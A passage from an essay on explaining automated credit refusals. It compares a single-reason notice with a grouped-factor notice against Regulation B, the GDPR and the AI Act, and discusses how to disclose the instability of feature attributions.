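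*The Attribution Impossibility* includes a template for disclosing instability in a model's documentation. It argues that the instability is a "known and foreseeable circumstance" under Article 13 of the AI Act, which governs the information that developers give to users of high-risk systems. The argument has some force, but the paper misdescribes the point it cites as concerning risks to fundamental rights. That point deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the next one covers fundamental rights. Article 13 has also been postponed to December 2027, and it does not give applicants a right to the information.

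A short disclosure is still sensible. This lender could write, "Total debt and monthly repayments are closely related, and their order changes between runs, so we report them together." The validation file should also include the counts from the table so that a reader can judge how serious the instability is.

A lender that buys its model will need some of these facts from the developer. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes documentation to accompany explanation algorithms and suggests it could help with Article 13, Article 86 and the GDPR's right to an explanation.

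### Two notices for the refused applicant

The lender could take the most common result of its 20 runs and send a short notice:

> We refused your application. The main reason was your total debt.

Or it could report the group and the results of its queries:

> We refused your application. Our scoring model gave you 80 points, and we refuse anyone with 50 or more. No member of staff took part in the decision. The main reason was your existing debt. We used your total debt of €36,000 and your monthly repayments of €680. A missed payment in March 2026 also counted against you, but less. If both debt figures had been half as large, you would have scored 44 and we would have approved the loan. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 68 and we would still have refused it. We attach all the information about you that the model used. You can correct it, give us your views, and ask a member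 of staff to review the decision.

An American notice would also need some standard wording, including a statement about discrimination and the name of the agency that supervises the lender. Leaving that aside, the two drafts compare as follows:

| Duty | Single reason | Group of related factors |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B: specific and accurate principal reasons | Doubtful, because it omits monthly repayments | Probably met, because it names both debt figures and the missed payment |
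| GDPR: which data the lender used, and how | Not met | Probably met |
| Article 86, where it applies: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not met | Probably met |

The single reason is true, since the model did use total debt and no other feature came first more often. But monthly repayments came first in eight of the 20 runs, so the lender would find it hard to argue that they were not a principal reason too. The short notice also gives the applicant no reason to check her repayment figure, which might include a loan she has already paid off.

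Naming the group without listing its members would be less acceptable. "Existing debt" alone might be too vague under Regulation B, for much the same reason as "purchasing history", and it would not tell a European applicant which records to check. A lender also should not group unrelated features to make a ranking look stable. Here the two figures describe the same loans, and the lender defined the group nine months before the decision.

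The longer notice reveals the score, the limit and two points on the model's response, which a lender might regard as secret. Under the European judgment, the lender could put its claim of secrecy to the authority or court, but it could not simply send the short notice instead. The lender should also record the rule it used to choose the what-if results, such as always testing each listed reason separately.

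The notice explains why the application was refused but does not justify the lending policy. An authority with access to the record could still check each factual statement in minutes, either against the applicant's documents or by running the stored model.
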